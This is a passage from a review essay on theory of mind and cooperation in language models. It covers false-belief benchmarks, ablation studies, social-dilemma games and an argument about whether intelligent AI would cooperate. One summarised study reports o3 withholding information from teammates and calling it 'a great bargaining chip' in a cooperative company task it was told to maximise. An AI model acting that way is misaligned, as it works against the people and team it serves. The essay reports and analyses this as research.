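| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 58.6, 68.0 | 73.2, 71.4 | 75.4, 77.5 |

Reasoning models scored higher in 7 of the 15 comparisons, including all five on ToMBench but none on ToMATO. Gong and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have no consistent advantage, and these results support that conclusion.

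They also argue that long reasoning hurts performance. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest, though effort made little difference on the other two sets. On HiToM's most deeply nested questions, R1 scored 20% and V3 scored 61%. R1's wrong answers on HiToM mostly followed very long reasoning, of around 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

A limit on response length may explain some of this more simply. Wherever they could change the setting, Gong and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is very roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. R1's errors cluster at about that length, so the limit may have cut off some responses before R1 had finished. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose to 70.6%, well above its score with reasoning off. Getachew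 and Saparov also found that R1's most common failure on their longer stories was to run out of tokens before answering.

A moderate amount of reasoning helped even the models that normally answer directly. When Gong and colleagues asked V3 to think step by step, its HiToM score rose from 66.5% to 72.3%.

The answer options also affected the results. A HiToM question can have 15 options, and Gong and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often tried to justify one of them instead of working through the story. Without the options, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, while Qwen3-8B's score with reasoning off fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. So whether a model scores higher with or without reasoning can depend on the test's format.

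### Altered stories

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested Anthropic's Claude with reasoning on and off, along with three other reasoning models. Claude answered every Sally-Anne question correctly either way, which left no room for reasoning to help.

The researchers then wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label and then reads "nike shoes" on it. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When they asked why, it corrected itself, since Jake had put the toys there. Over seven stories with two questions each, Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning and 7 without. The other reasoning models scored 9 or 9.5.

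De Haan and colleagues think reasoning helps a model find the right answer more reliably without giving it a new ability. Claude's correction fits this view, but 14 questions are too few to show how large the benefit is.

About three quarters of the lost points came from two stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while Adu is out. The researchers expected models to realise that Adu would see the flower as soon as he came in, but every model answered that he would look on the chest. They suggest the right answer requires picturing the scene. But the story says Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, so "where will he look?" could mean where he will look first. Without scores from people, it is hard to tell whether the models or the question was at fault.

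### Do the two studies conflict?

The results conflict very little on short questions about beliefs. On ToMBench's belief questions, the reasoning model R1 scored 90% and V3 scored 81%, and reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 66% to 83%. Reasoning mostly didn't help with deeply nested beliefs, where the length limit may have mattered, or with ToMATO's conversations, where most of the drops in score were small.

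Results can also differ because researchers count different things as success. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues collected in 2025 with reworded Sally-Anne stories. In half of the comparison the character misses the move and has a false belief, and in the other half the character has a true one. These are the percentages for o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Reasoning effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
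| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| Medium | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| High | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became more likely to say that a character was mistaken, whether or not the character was. It got no better at telling the two cases apart, but if it were tested only on false beliefs, reasoning would seem to have made it almost perfect.

This didn't happen with every model. OpenAI's o1 scored above 95% on false beliefs at every effort level, and its true-belief score rose from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort.

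The kind of reasoning may matter more than the amount. As van Duijn and colleagues describe, Kim's team also had models list several guesses about what a character believes and then reweigh them after each of the character's actions, much as the Bayesian Reciprocator updates its beliefs about a partner. Models using this method did better on several tests than the leading reasoning models of the time, and wrote less text.

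### Model size and the word "thinks"

Larger models generally do better on reasoning tests, so researchers can also ask whether theory of mind improves with size. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 17 models 192 versions of the false-belief task. In each version, a character puts an object somewhere, and a second character moves it while the first is either present or absent. The question uses either "thinks", as in "John thinks the wine is in the…", or an action, as in "John goes to get the wine from the…".

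The table shows the percentage of correct answers for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The scores come from the end of the main training on text, before any training to follow instructions. Size is in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

| Size | Absent, "goes" | Absent, "thinks" | Present, "goes" | Present, "thinks" | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
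| 1 | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 | 52 |
| 7 | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 | 57 |
| 13 | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 | 64 |
| 32 | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 | 73 |

Guessing between the two possible locations would score 50%. The largest model is nearly perfect when the character is absent during the move and the question uses the word "thinks", which is how researchers usually test this. When the character watched the move, the model scores well below chance with the same wording. The average score still improves steadily with size, so larger models seem to get better at this task, but by much less than their false-belief scores suggest.

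Kouwenhoven and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the effect of "thinks". People who say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" often doubt that Bo went, since otherwise they would say "knows". A model trained on human writing may learn that "thinks" signals a mistaken belief. To test this, they measured how one OLMo 2 model's internal activity differed between "thinks" and "goes" questions, then added or subtracted the difference as the model answered. Adding it to "goes" questions improved false-belief answers and worsened true-belief answers, while subtracting it had the opposite effect. So the word itself seems to influence the answer, regardless of what the character saw.

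Models that were trained after the main stage to follow instructions or to reason did better overall than models without such training. Instruction training made models less sensitive to wording, while reasoning training made them more sensitive to it. The estimates for reasoning training are imprecise, but they fit o3-mini's tendency to attribute false beliefs too often.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a larger study by Sean Trott and colleagues, in which sensitivity to what a character knows increased with model size across 41 models. But theory of mind does not automatically come with fluent language. OLMo 2 passed a grammar test very early in training but rose above chance on false-belief questions much later.

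### Following events and following beliefs

A model might fail a theory-of-mind question because it lost track of the story. To check this, Getachew and Saparov gave models stories of 100 events and asked pairs of questions with the same answer. One question in each pair took the form "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The other didn't mention beliefs and took the form "When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go?"

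Every model did better on the event question than on the belief question. The Qwen 3.5 models never got the belief question right when they got the matching event question wrong. Following events therefore seems to be necessary for following beliefs in these stories, but it isn't enough. To answer the belief question, a model also has to work out which moment in the story matters, which the event question already specifies.

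GPT-5.4 scored only 9 percentage points higher than the much older GPT-4 on the belief question. With 100 stories per model, a gap that small could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 is among the newest models in these studies, but developers have since released stronger ones, so the best systems may no longer have this weakness.

Models that did well on one kind of theory-of-mind question didn't always do well on another. In a separate comparison, o3-mini was the best model on three of four tasks and the worst on the fourth, which asked what one character thinks another believes. On that task, it often named the room where the characters first met, a shortcut that needs no theory of mind.

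### Do theory of mind and implied meaning share components?

Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching people's answers and matching the computation behind them. This distinction is easier to apply to a language model than to a person, because researchers can switch off parts of the model and see which abilities get worse. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) did this in *On Emergent Social World Models* to test whether theory of mind shares components with understanding implied meaning, such as recognising that "it's cold in here" may be a request to close the window.

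Across 48 models, average scores on theory of mind and on implied meaning had a correlation of 0.68. Differences in size and training could produce such a correlation even if the two abilities shared nothing, much as a general factor can appear without a single mechanism. But after controlling for model size and type of training, theory-of-mind scores still predicted implied-meaning scores better than general language scores did.

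They then looked inside 20 of the models, in four steps:

1. They gave each model stories that require theory of mind and similar stories that don't. In one, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out. In another, a printed bus schedule is out of date because the times have changed.
2. They found the units in the network whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of all units.
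3. They set those units to zero and tested the model again.
4. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of units that had responded about equally to both kinds of story.

Setting the selected units to zero lowered scores on tests of theory of mind and implied meaning more than zeroing the comparison units did. Scores on general language tests did not reliably fall.

However, the extra damage was small. Disabling the selected units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 on the study's statistical scale, only 0.06 more than disabling the comparison units did. For implied meaning, the drop was 0.30, only 0.07 more than with the comparison units. So about three quarters of the damage seems to occur whichever set of units is disabled. Only three of the researchers' eight methods of selecting units gave a clear difference from the comparison units. The researchers also couldn't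 confirm that implied meaning suffered more than general language did.

Losing the selected units also harmed entity tracking, which means keeping track of where things are as a story changes, about as much as it harmed theory of mind. It harmed analogy solving less consistently. This suggests that theory of mind and understanding implied meaning share a cause, but that part of this cause is a general ability to keep track of a situation.

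*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a general component. The study, mainly of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, examined attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in a text to another. One group of heads tracks whether a representation differs from reality. It does this for a character's outdated belief, for an outdated photograph, and even in tasks that use no natural language.

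Tsvilodub's method would tend to miss these heads because it selects units that respond differently to outdated beliefs and outdated objects such as bus schedules, which leaves out anything that handles both the same way. The two studies are therefore compatible. A model could have a general mechanism for detecting mismatches and also some components that deal mainly with minds, and Sahin and colleagues leave this possibility open.

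Training a model in better algebra methods may do little for these general components, which could be one reason reasoning models have such an uneven advantage. But a shared component doesn't show that one ability produced the other, because training on human writing rewards a model for both and it may have learned them together. It also doesn't show that the human brain works the same way.

### Knowing what someone believes and acting on it

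An agent can know what another will do but fail to use that knowledge. Van Duijn and colleagues compare this to correctly predicting that an opponent will play rock, then playing scissors. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4 played the game battle of the sexes. When asked, it could say that the players should take turns, but it did not take turns itself.

Yuling Gu and colleagues found a similar gap in very short stories, where GPT-4o could identify what a character was unaware of but often didn't apply this to the character's behaviour. In one story, a shopper picks up a sealed tube of crisps with mould inside and walks to the till. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that the shopper was unaware of the mould. It was right only about half the time about whether the shopper would pay or complain, and did much worse at judging whether paying was reasonable.

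Reasoning doesn't reliably bring language models up to the human level in theory of mind. In Decrypto, a word game in which players have to judge what others will make of their hints, van Duijn and colleagues report that language models did worse than people and even than a simple program based on word similarity. They also found that reasoning models did worse than older models without reasoning.

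*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested action more directly with 11 vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Two agents move around a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains money. One agent knows which box has the money and must either help or mislead the other. Over ten rounds, the agents can move, turn, change their facial expressions and sometimes talk. At the end, the box nearer to the uninformed agent opens.

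The researchers told the informed agent to consider what its partner would infer in half of the trials, and to act directly on its own preferences in the other half. This instruction should matter most when the agents compete. An agent that ignores its partner's beliefs should walk to the money and reveal its location, while one that considers them should lead its partner to the empty box. But the instruction made no reliable difference to any of the models.

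Most models didn't give clear signals with their movement and gaze. InternVL3.5-14B did when it was supposed to help, but its partner's final choice was almost unrelated to those signals. Several models mostly chose the same box regardless of where the money was. PCM-LLM, which combines a language model with a theory-of-mind component that its designers built in, succeeded in every condition. So an artificial agent with an explicit link between beliefs and actions can do the task.

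It is less clear that the other models failed because they couldn't act on beliefs they had correctly inferred. None of the study's measures record whether a model could have said what its partner believed. Some models may have had trouble with the images. MiniCPM-V4.5 behaved much the same when the researchers replaced its view of the room with a blank picture, and in the cooperative trials the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 gave clearer signals without the images than with them. The researchers tested no vision-language model above 15 billion parameters and none of the leading companies' closed models, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current systems can do.

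## Do more capable artificial agents cooperate more?

Developers can make an artificial agent more capable by giving it a larger network, more training or more time to reason. Any of these could change how well the agent cooperates, how willing it is to cooperate, or both. Most studies report only how often an agent cooperates, so it is hard to tell which of the two has changed.

### Apples and wolves

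In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of small neural networks to play two simple video games. Each network learned by trial and error, with rewards only for its own success.

In Gathering, two players collect apples, which grow back after a delay. A player can fire a beam at its rival, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Removing the rival earns no reward directly, but it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and they earn more if they are close together when one catches it.

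*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) reports that players in Gathering fired more often when their networks had more internal units, however scarce the apples were. Wolves with larger networks, however, hunted together more often.

The explanation is that a larger network can learn harder behaviour. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, which hardly depends on the other player. In Wolfpack, meeting up with a partner is harder than hunting alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player could pick 3 apples in the time it takes to aim the beam, and that a successful attack gains it 6. If it succeeds 30% of the time, an attack gains 1.8 apples on average, less than the 3 it could have picked, so training discourages attacks. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the average gain is 4.8, so training encourages them. Similarly, a more capable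 wolf learns to cooperate because it succeeds more often in meeting its partner.

Among selfish learners, greater capacity can increase or reduce cooperation, depending on whether the helpful or the harmful behaviour is more difficult. A table of payoffs doesn't show which is more difficult. When Leibo and colleagues reduced their two games to such tables, both produced prisoner's dilemmas.

Networks that gave more weight to later rewards also defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the extra apples from an attack come later. These were tiny networks that treated each other as part of the environment, so we can learn little about modern systems from the size of the effects. The argument about difficulty should still apply to any agent that learns from its own rewards.

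### Reasoning and one-shot giving

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether reasoning makes language models less generous. In its four-player public goods game, each dollar a player contributes pays 50 cents to every player, including the contributor.

OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, and in 33% when it had to work through 15 reasoning steps first. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that follows such a plan may be obeying an instruction to be selfish.

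The researchers also compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model cooperated, first without reasoning and then with it. The last column gives the average percentage of a sum of money that the model gave away in a dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse or retaliate.

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Share given away |
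| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 50, 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 47, 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 49, 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100, 96 | 99, 93 | 41, 32 |

Every figure is lower with reasoning, but in the first two games the drops for Claude are much smaller than those for the other pairs. Claude is the only model that was run both with and without reasoning. The other pairs also differ in training, which may account for some of their larger drops.

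These games are one-shot, so they test disposition more than skill. The dictator game is the purest test because the giver doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do. Reasoning reduced giving in that game by 8 to 21 percentage points, a much smaller drop than in the other two games. DeepSeek-V3 gave away half its money in the dictator game but almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model can be generous in one game and not in another.

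A model may also cooperate because it hasn't understood the game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. A model that understands the payoffs should cooperate almost every time. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 did so, but the older Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did not. GPT-4o's 95% cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore harder to interpret as generosity.

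Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o then contributed less too. Groups with more o1 members earned less.

Clever people often do better than this in repeated games, but the comparison is a little unfair to o1 because the researchers didn't tell the models that the game would be repeated, only that "future interactions are uncertain". o1 may have been slow to cooperate because it hadn't been told that a good reputation would be useful.

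### Twenty-five models and 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and ten games about cooperation. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number of rounds.

The models differed more in how often they cooperated than in coordination or strategic depth. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 for coordination and from 0.54 to 0.90 for strategic depth, which was measured in games that require working out how far others will reason. Affonso concludes that the models have much the same strategic competence but differ in how disposed they are to cooperate.

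The payoffs suggest that some of the difference is competence after all. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation paid 3 points each and joint defection 1 each, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner nothing. One of the scripted opponents played tit for tat. Against it, a model could earn the following over ten rounds:

| Behaviour | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Always defect | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 |
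| Always cooperate | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 |

A purely selfish player should cooperate nine times here. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 2.1% of rounds after its partner had cooperated, so against an opponent like this it would earn less than half of what it could, which is bad play whether or not the model is selfish. Constant defection is the best response to some of the other scripted opponents, such as those that never change their behaviour. But a strategic depth score that places GPT-5 Nano close to the leading models is probably too coarse to measure how well models play repeated games.

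Opus 4.6's cooperation was also strongly conditional. It cooperated in 93% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5% after its partner had defected, which is close to tit for tat. Its overall cooperation rate of 71.5% therefore depends heavily on which partners it played against.

### Developer, size and generation

Affonso reports that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size, its generation or whether it is a reasoning model. The supporting table compares developers but has no figures for size or reasoning. In a rough check using the published cooperation rates, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variation between the 25 models, but sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes as the developers' groups would account for 25% on average.

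The pattern is clearest among the nine leading models, which all played against the same scripted programs. Anthropic's four cooperated in 69% to 72% of rounds, OpenAI's three in 23%, 48% and 54%, and Google's two in 36% and 56%. Among the cheaper models, Anthropic's two cooperated about 40% of the time, well within the ranges for OpenAI's and Google's models. So the developer seems to matter for the leading models, but there is little evidence that this holds generally.

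Reasoning made little difference in these repeated games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 40% of rounds without reasoning and 39% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 29% without it and 27% with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than V3 (37% against 31%), although R1 had never cooperated in Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma or public goods game. These results fit the finding that people who reason well tend to cooperate less in one-shot games but not usually in repeated ones.

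Larger models cooperated more within some families. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated in about 40% of rounds, and its larger Sonnet and Opus models in about 70%. But the models faced different opponents. The nine leading models played only scripted programs, while the 16 mostly cheaper models, including Haiku, also played one another. As a result, Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and Haiku 4.5's in only 50%.

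If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus did, and had responded to it as usual, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first instead of 37%. That would close nearly half the gap between the two models. This correction is probably too large, since Opus's own cooperation must have encouraged some of its opponents to cooperate. Even so, the raw gap is a poor measure of the effect of model size.

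OpenAI's small models can be compared more fairly, because they all faced the same kinds of opponents. In both generations, the larger model cooperated more. GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated in 15% of rounds and the larger GPT-4.1 Mini in 39%, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5% and the larger GPT-5 Mini in 6.3%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Gemini 3 Pro were almost equal, at 57% and 56%. Across developers, size is a poor predictor of cooperation. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, cooperated in 20% of rounds, and Mistral's Ministral, with 14 billion, in 38%. Llama also cooperated more often after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated.

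Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% in version 2.0 to 29% in 2.5 and 57% in 3. General progress in AI can't easily explain both trends. More recent releases also went against these trends, with GPT-5.4 cooperating more than GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperating less than Gemini 3 Pro.

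Successive model generations differ in their training data, their size and the way developers train them to behave, so these comparisons can't show which change was responsible. Affonso also overstates one result, warning that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. Cooperation fell from 50% to 6%, so the newer model defected about twice as often.

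All these rates could shift with the wording of the prompt. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three models play games in English and Vietnamese, and found that the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. A difference of a few percentage points between two models therefore means very little.

### The last round

As long as a model understands the game, a known last round tests its disposition much as a one-shot game does, and better than the average over all ten rounds. These are Affonso's figures for four of the models, as percentages:

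| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 56 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 61 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 54 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 47 | 1.5 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro behaved alike in round 9 but completely differently in round 10, the last round. People usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. Opus cooperated much more often than that, and Gemini less often. GPT-4.1 cooperated far more than GPT-4.1 Nano over the whole game, but its last round suggests that it was mostly better at seeing when cooperation was useful, rather than more generous.

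Opus may have learned to value cooperation for its own sake. It cites fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning, even in the last round. Or it may fail to apply the logic of a known ending to its choice, a possibility Affonso acknowledges the experiment can't rule out. That seems less likely for such a strong model, but it's hard to rule out that Opus cooperates out of habit. Each leading model played each scripted opponent only once per game, so the individual figures are imprecise.

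De Melo and colleagues found similar variety in 20-round prisoner's dilemmas. The newer models they tested, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection in the last round. They played against scripted partners that were either generous or extortionate, and each partner had a reputation and a face that showed emotions. The newer models relied mainly on how the partner played and on its reputation, while facial expressions mattered only in some conditions.

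The newer models seem better at working out which signals matter, and all of them understood the harmony game. They still played the last rounds differently, which suggests that the improvement in skill didn't give them a common disposition. Developers have since released stronger models, which could behave differently.

### Unwilling or unable?

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed the dilemma. Ten copies of a model worked for an imaginary company over 20 rounds. Each copy had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they liked. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the company's total revenue.

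A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting tasks immediately. The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, the agents still had to answer them, so a low score should mean they were unwilling to share. When the system answered all the requests, a low score should mean the agents had trouble requesting and submitting. The table shows each model's output as a percentage of the program's.

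| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Yadav and colleagues measured capability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model gives better answers. The correlation between these scores and output in the first column was 0.16. They conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, but with eight models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the true relationship could be strongly positive, strongly negative or absent. Output in the first column also depends on both skill and willingness to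 cooperate, so even a precise correlation would not show which of the two is related to capability.

o3 is the most convincing case of unwillingness. It did almost perfectly when the system answered requests for it and very badly when it had to answer them itself. The agents wrote private notes before acting, and 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nobody had mentioned bargaining. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output.

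Withholding earned o3 nothing directly and left all the agents worse off, so it doesn't show that o3 was pursuing its own revenue. The model seems to have treated an easy joint task as a negotiation. Each agent could also see a board listing everyone's individual revenue, which may have made the task look like a contest. Hiding the board, along with some other messages and the agents' earlier notes, raised o3's output by 22%.

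### The puzzle of o3-mini

The researchers also classify o3-mini as unwilling, but its results are strange. With nothing automated, it answered 94.6% of requests and produced half the maximum output. Automating requests should have made its work easier, yet its output dropped to 17.2%.

o3-mini does not seem to have been simply unwilling to share, since it answered 76.5% of requests when they were automated. An unwilling agent should have ignored requests in both conditions. But o3-mini submitted only 61% of its completed tasks with requests automated, down from 95%. Submitting a task doesn't involve sharing, and an agent maximizing only its own revenue would submit every task it could.

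Overload is a better explanation. In every round, the system sent requests to every listed holder of each missing piece, so agents received long lists of requests along with their own tasks. Messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. Moderate failure rates also compound when a task needs four pieces. If each piece came from one request and requests succeeded independently, the chance of getting all four on the first attempt would fall from 0.946⁴, or 80%, to 0.765⁴, or 34%. Forgetting to submit some finished tasks would reduce output further.

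The private notes support this explanation. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained clear language about withholding or leverage, compared with 39% of o3's. In the runs that produced these notes, o3-mini completed an average of just 27 tasks, so it was doing badly with almost no sign of bargaining. The bonus for sharing raised its output by only 20%, less than the 25% gain from spelling out the best procedure.

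The 94.6% figure is uncertain. The measure includes information that nobody asked for, which is why Gemini 2.5 Pro's response rate was 108%. An appendix also gives 70.5% for what appear to be the same o3-mini runs. If the lower figure is right, o3-mini didn't become less responsive when the system took over the requests, and the drop in output must have had another cause.

Automating requests gives each agent much more to read and do, so it doesn't isolate willingness as cleanly as Yadav and colleagues intended. A better test would keep the number of requests the same and change only who makes them. GPT-5-mini may be a mixed case, because about 8% of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage, but clear instructions doubled its output and helped more than the bonus did.

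### Contracts and mediators

Some agents will cooperate only when it benefits them, so researchers have also tested whether changing the rules makes them cooperate more. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas. In the unmodified one-shot games, all six always defected, regardless of their size or whether they used reasoning.

The models in CoopEval had instructions to pursue their own payoff, and defecting in a one-shot dilemma is the right way to do that. Their defection shows that they understood the games and followed their instructions, but it is little evidence of how they would behave without such a goal. It therefore need not conflict with Opus 4.6's generosity in last rounds.

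Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms, one at a time. In the first, players met the same partner repeatedly. In the second, partners changed, but players could see their past behaviour. The third was a mediator, a neutral program that players could ask to choose for them, and the fourth was a contract to make payments that depended on what each player did. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Repeated play produced much less cooperation when partners changed.

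In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both use it, and defect for a player who uses it alone. If Blue uses the mediator, Red gets 2 by using it too, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating without it. If Blue defects without the mediator, Red gets 1 by either using it or defecting. Using the mediator is therefore never worse for Red than defecting, and sometimes better.

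A contract can go further. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. The game then looks like this, with Red's points first:

| | Blue cooperates | Blue defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Red defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns Red 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever Blue does, so Red doesn't need to trust Blue or care about Blue's welfare. But both have to agree to the contract, and someone has to enforce it, which can be the hardest part outside a simulation.

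The researchers also simulated selection by letting models that earned more become more common. In an unmodified one-shot dilemma, this favours defectors. With the mechanisms in place, it significantly increased cooperation, presumably because models that used the mechanisms well earned more. The simulation only changed how common each existing model was, so it doesn't show what training under these rules would produce.

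The models mostly cited their own payoff when explaining their decisions, so CoopEval is mainly evidence of cooperative skill. It suggests that capable models can cooperate without caring about one another if the rules make cooperation worthwhile, and that they stop when it is no longer worthwhile.

### When more memory hurts

A longer memory is another kind of capability, and reciprocity depends on remembering what a partner did. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven openly available models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. They told the models to aim for long-term reward and varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80.

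When they could see no past rounds, most models tended to defect. Seeing two rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, but a longer history often reduced it again. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two past rounds visible and 21% with 80. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher throughout.

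One likely reason is that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and a long record keeps both visible for many rounds. When the researchers replaced the visible history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation, cooperation largely recovered, so the problem was the content of the history and not simply the length of the prompt. Cooperation also generally fell less when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

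This is a failure of skill, because the models were instructed to earn as much as they could over the long run and earned less. In a trust game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell from 51% with two rounds of history to 10% with 80, and its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. The Bayesian Reciprocator avoids this problem by inferring whether a partner's defection was an accident or a justified response. The models had the same evidence, but many apparently didn't use it that way.

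Liu and colleagues also trained one of the models, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games, including the three it hadn't trained on. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned either to look further ahead or just to cooperate.

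## Would advanced AI cooperate because it is intelligent?

Current models range from almost constant defection to cooperation even in a known last round, so their behaviour is a poor guide to much more capable systems. Some researchers argue from general principles instead. The optimistic argument goes like this:

1. Cooperation pays. An agent gets more of what it wants by working with others than by fighting or cheating them.
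2. Intelligent agents see what pays, and do it.
3. So intelligent agents cooperate.

The conclusion is only about behaviour. A purely selfish agent could accept both premises, so the argument doesn't show that an intelligent AI would care about anyone. Showing that would require another premise, for example that agents who cooperate for long enough come to value their partners. Supporters don't always say which of the two conclusions they are defending.

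### Goertzel and Millidge

Ben Goertzel has worked for decades on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), he grants that a very intelligent mind could in theory have any goal. In practice, he thinks, certain kinds of mind develop certain kinds of values. For example, mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and show more warmth, and people feel compassion for a wider range of creatures than other mammals do. He adds that developers will start an AI off with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some people, rather than pick it at random from all possible minds.

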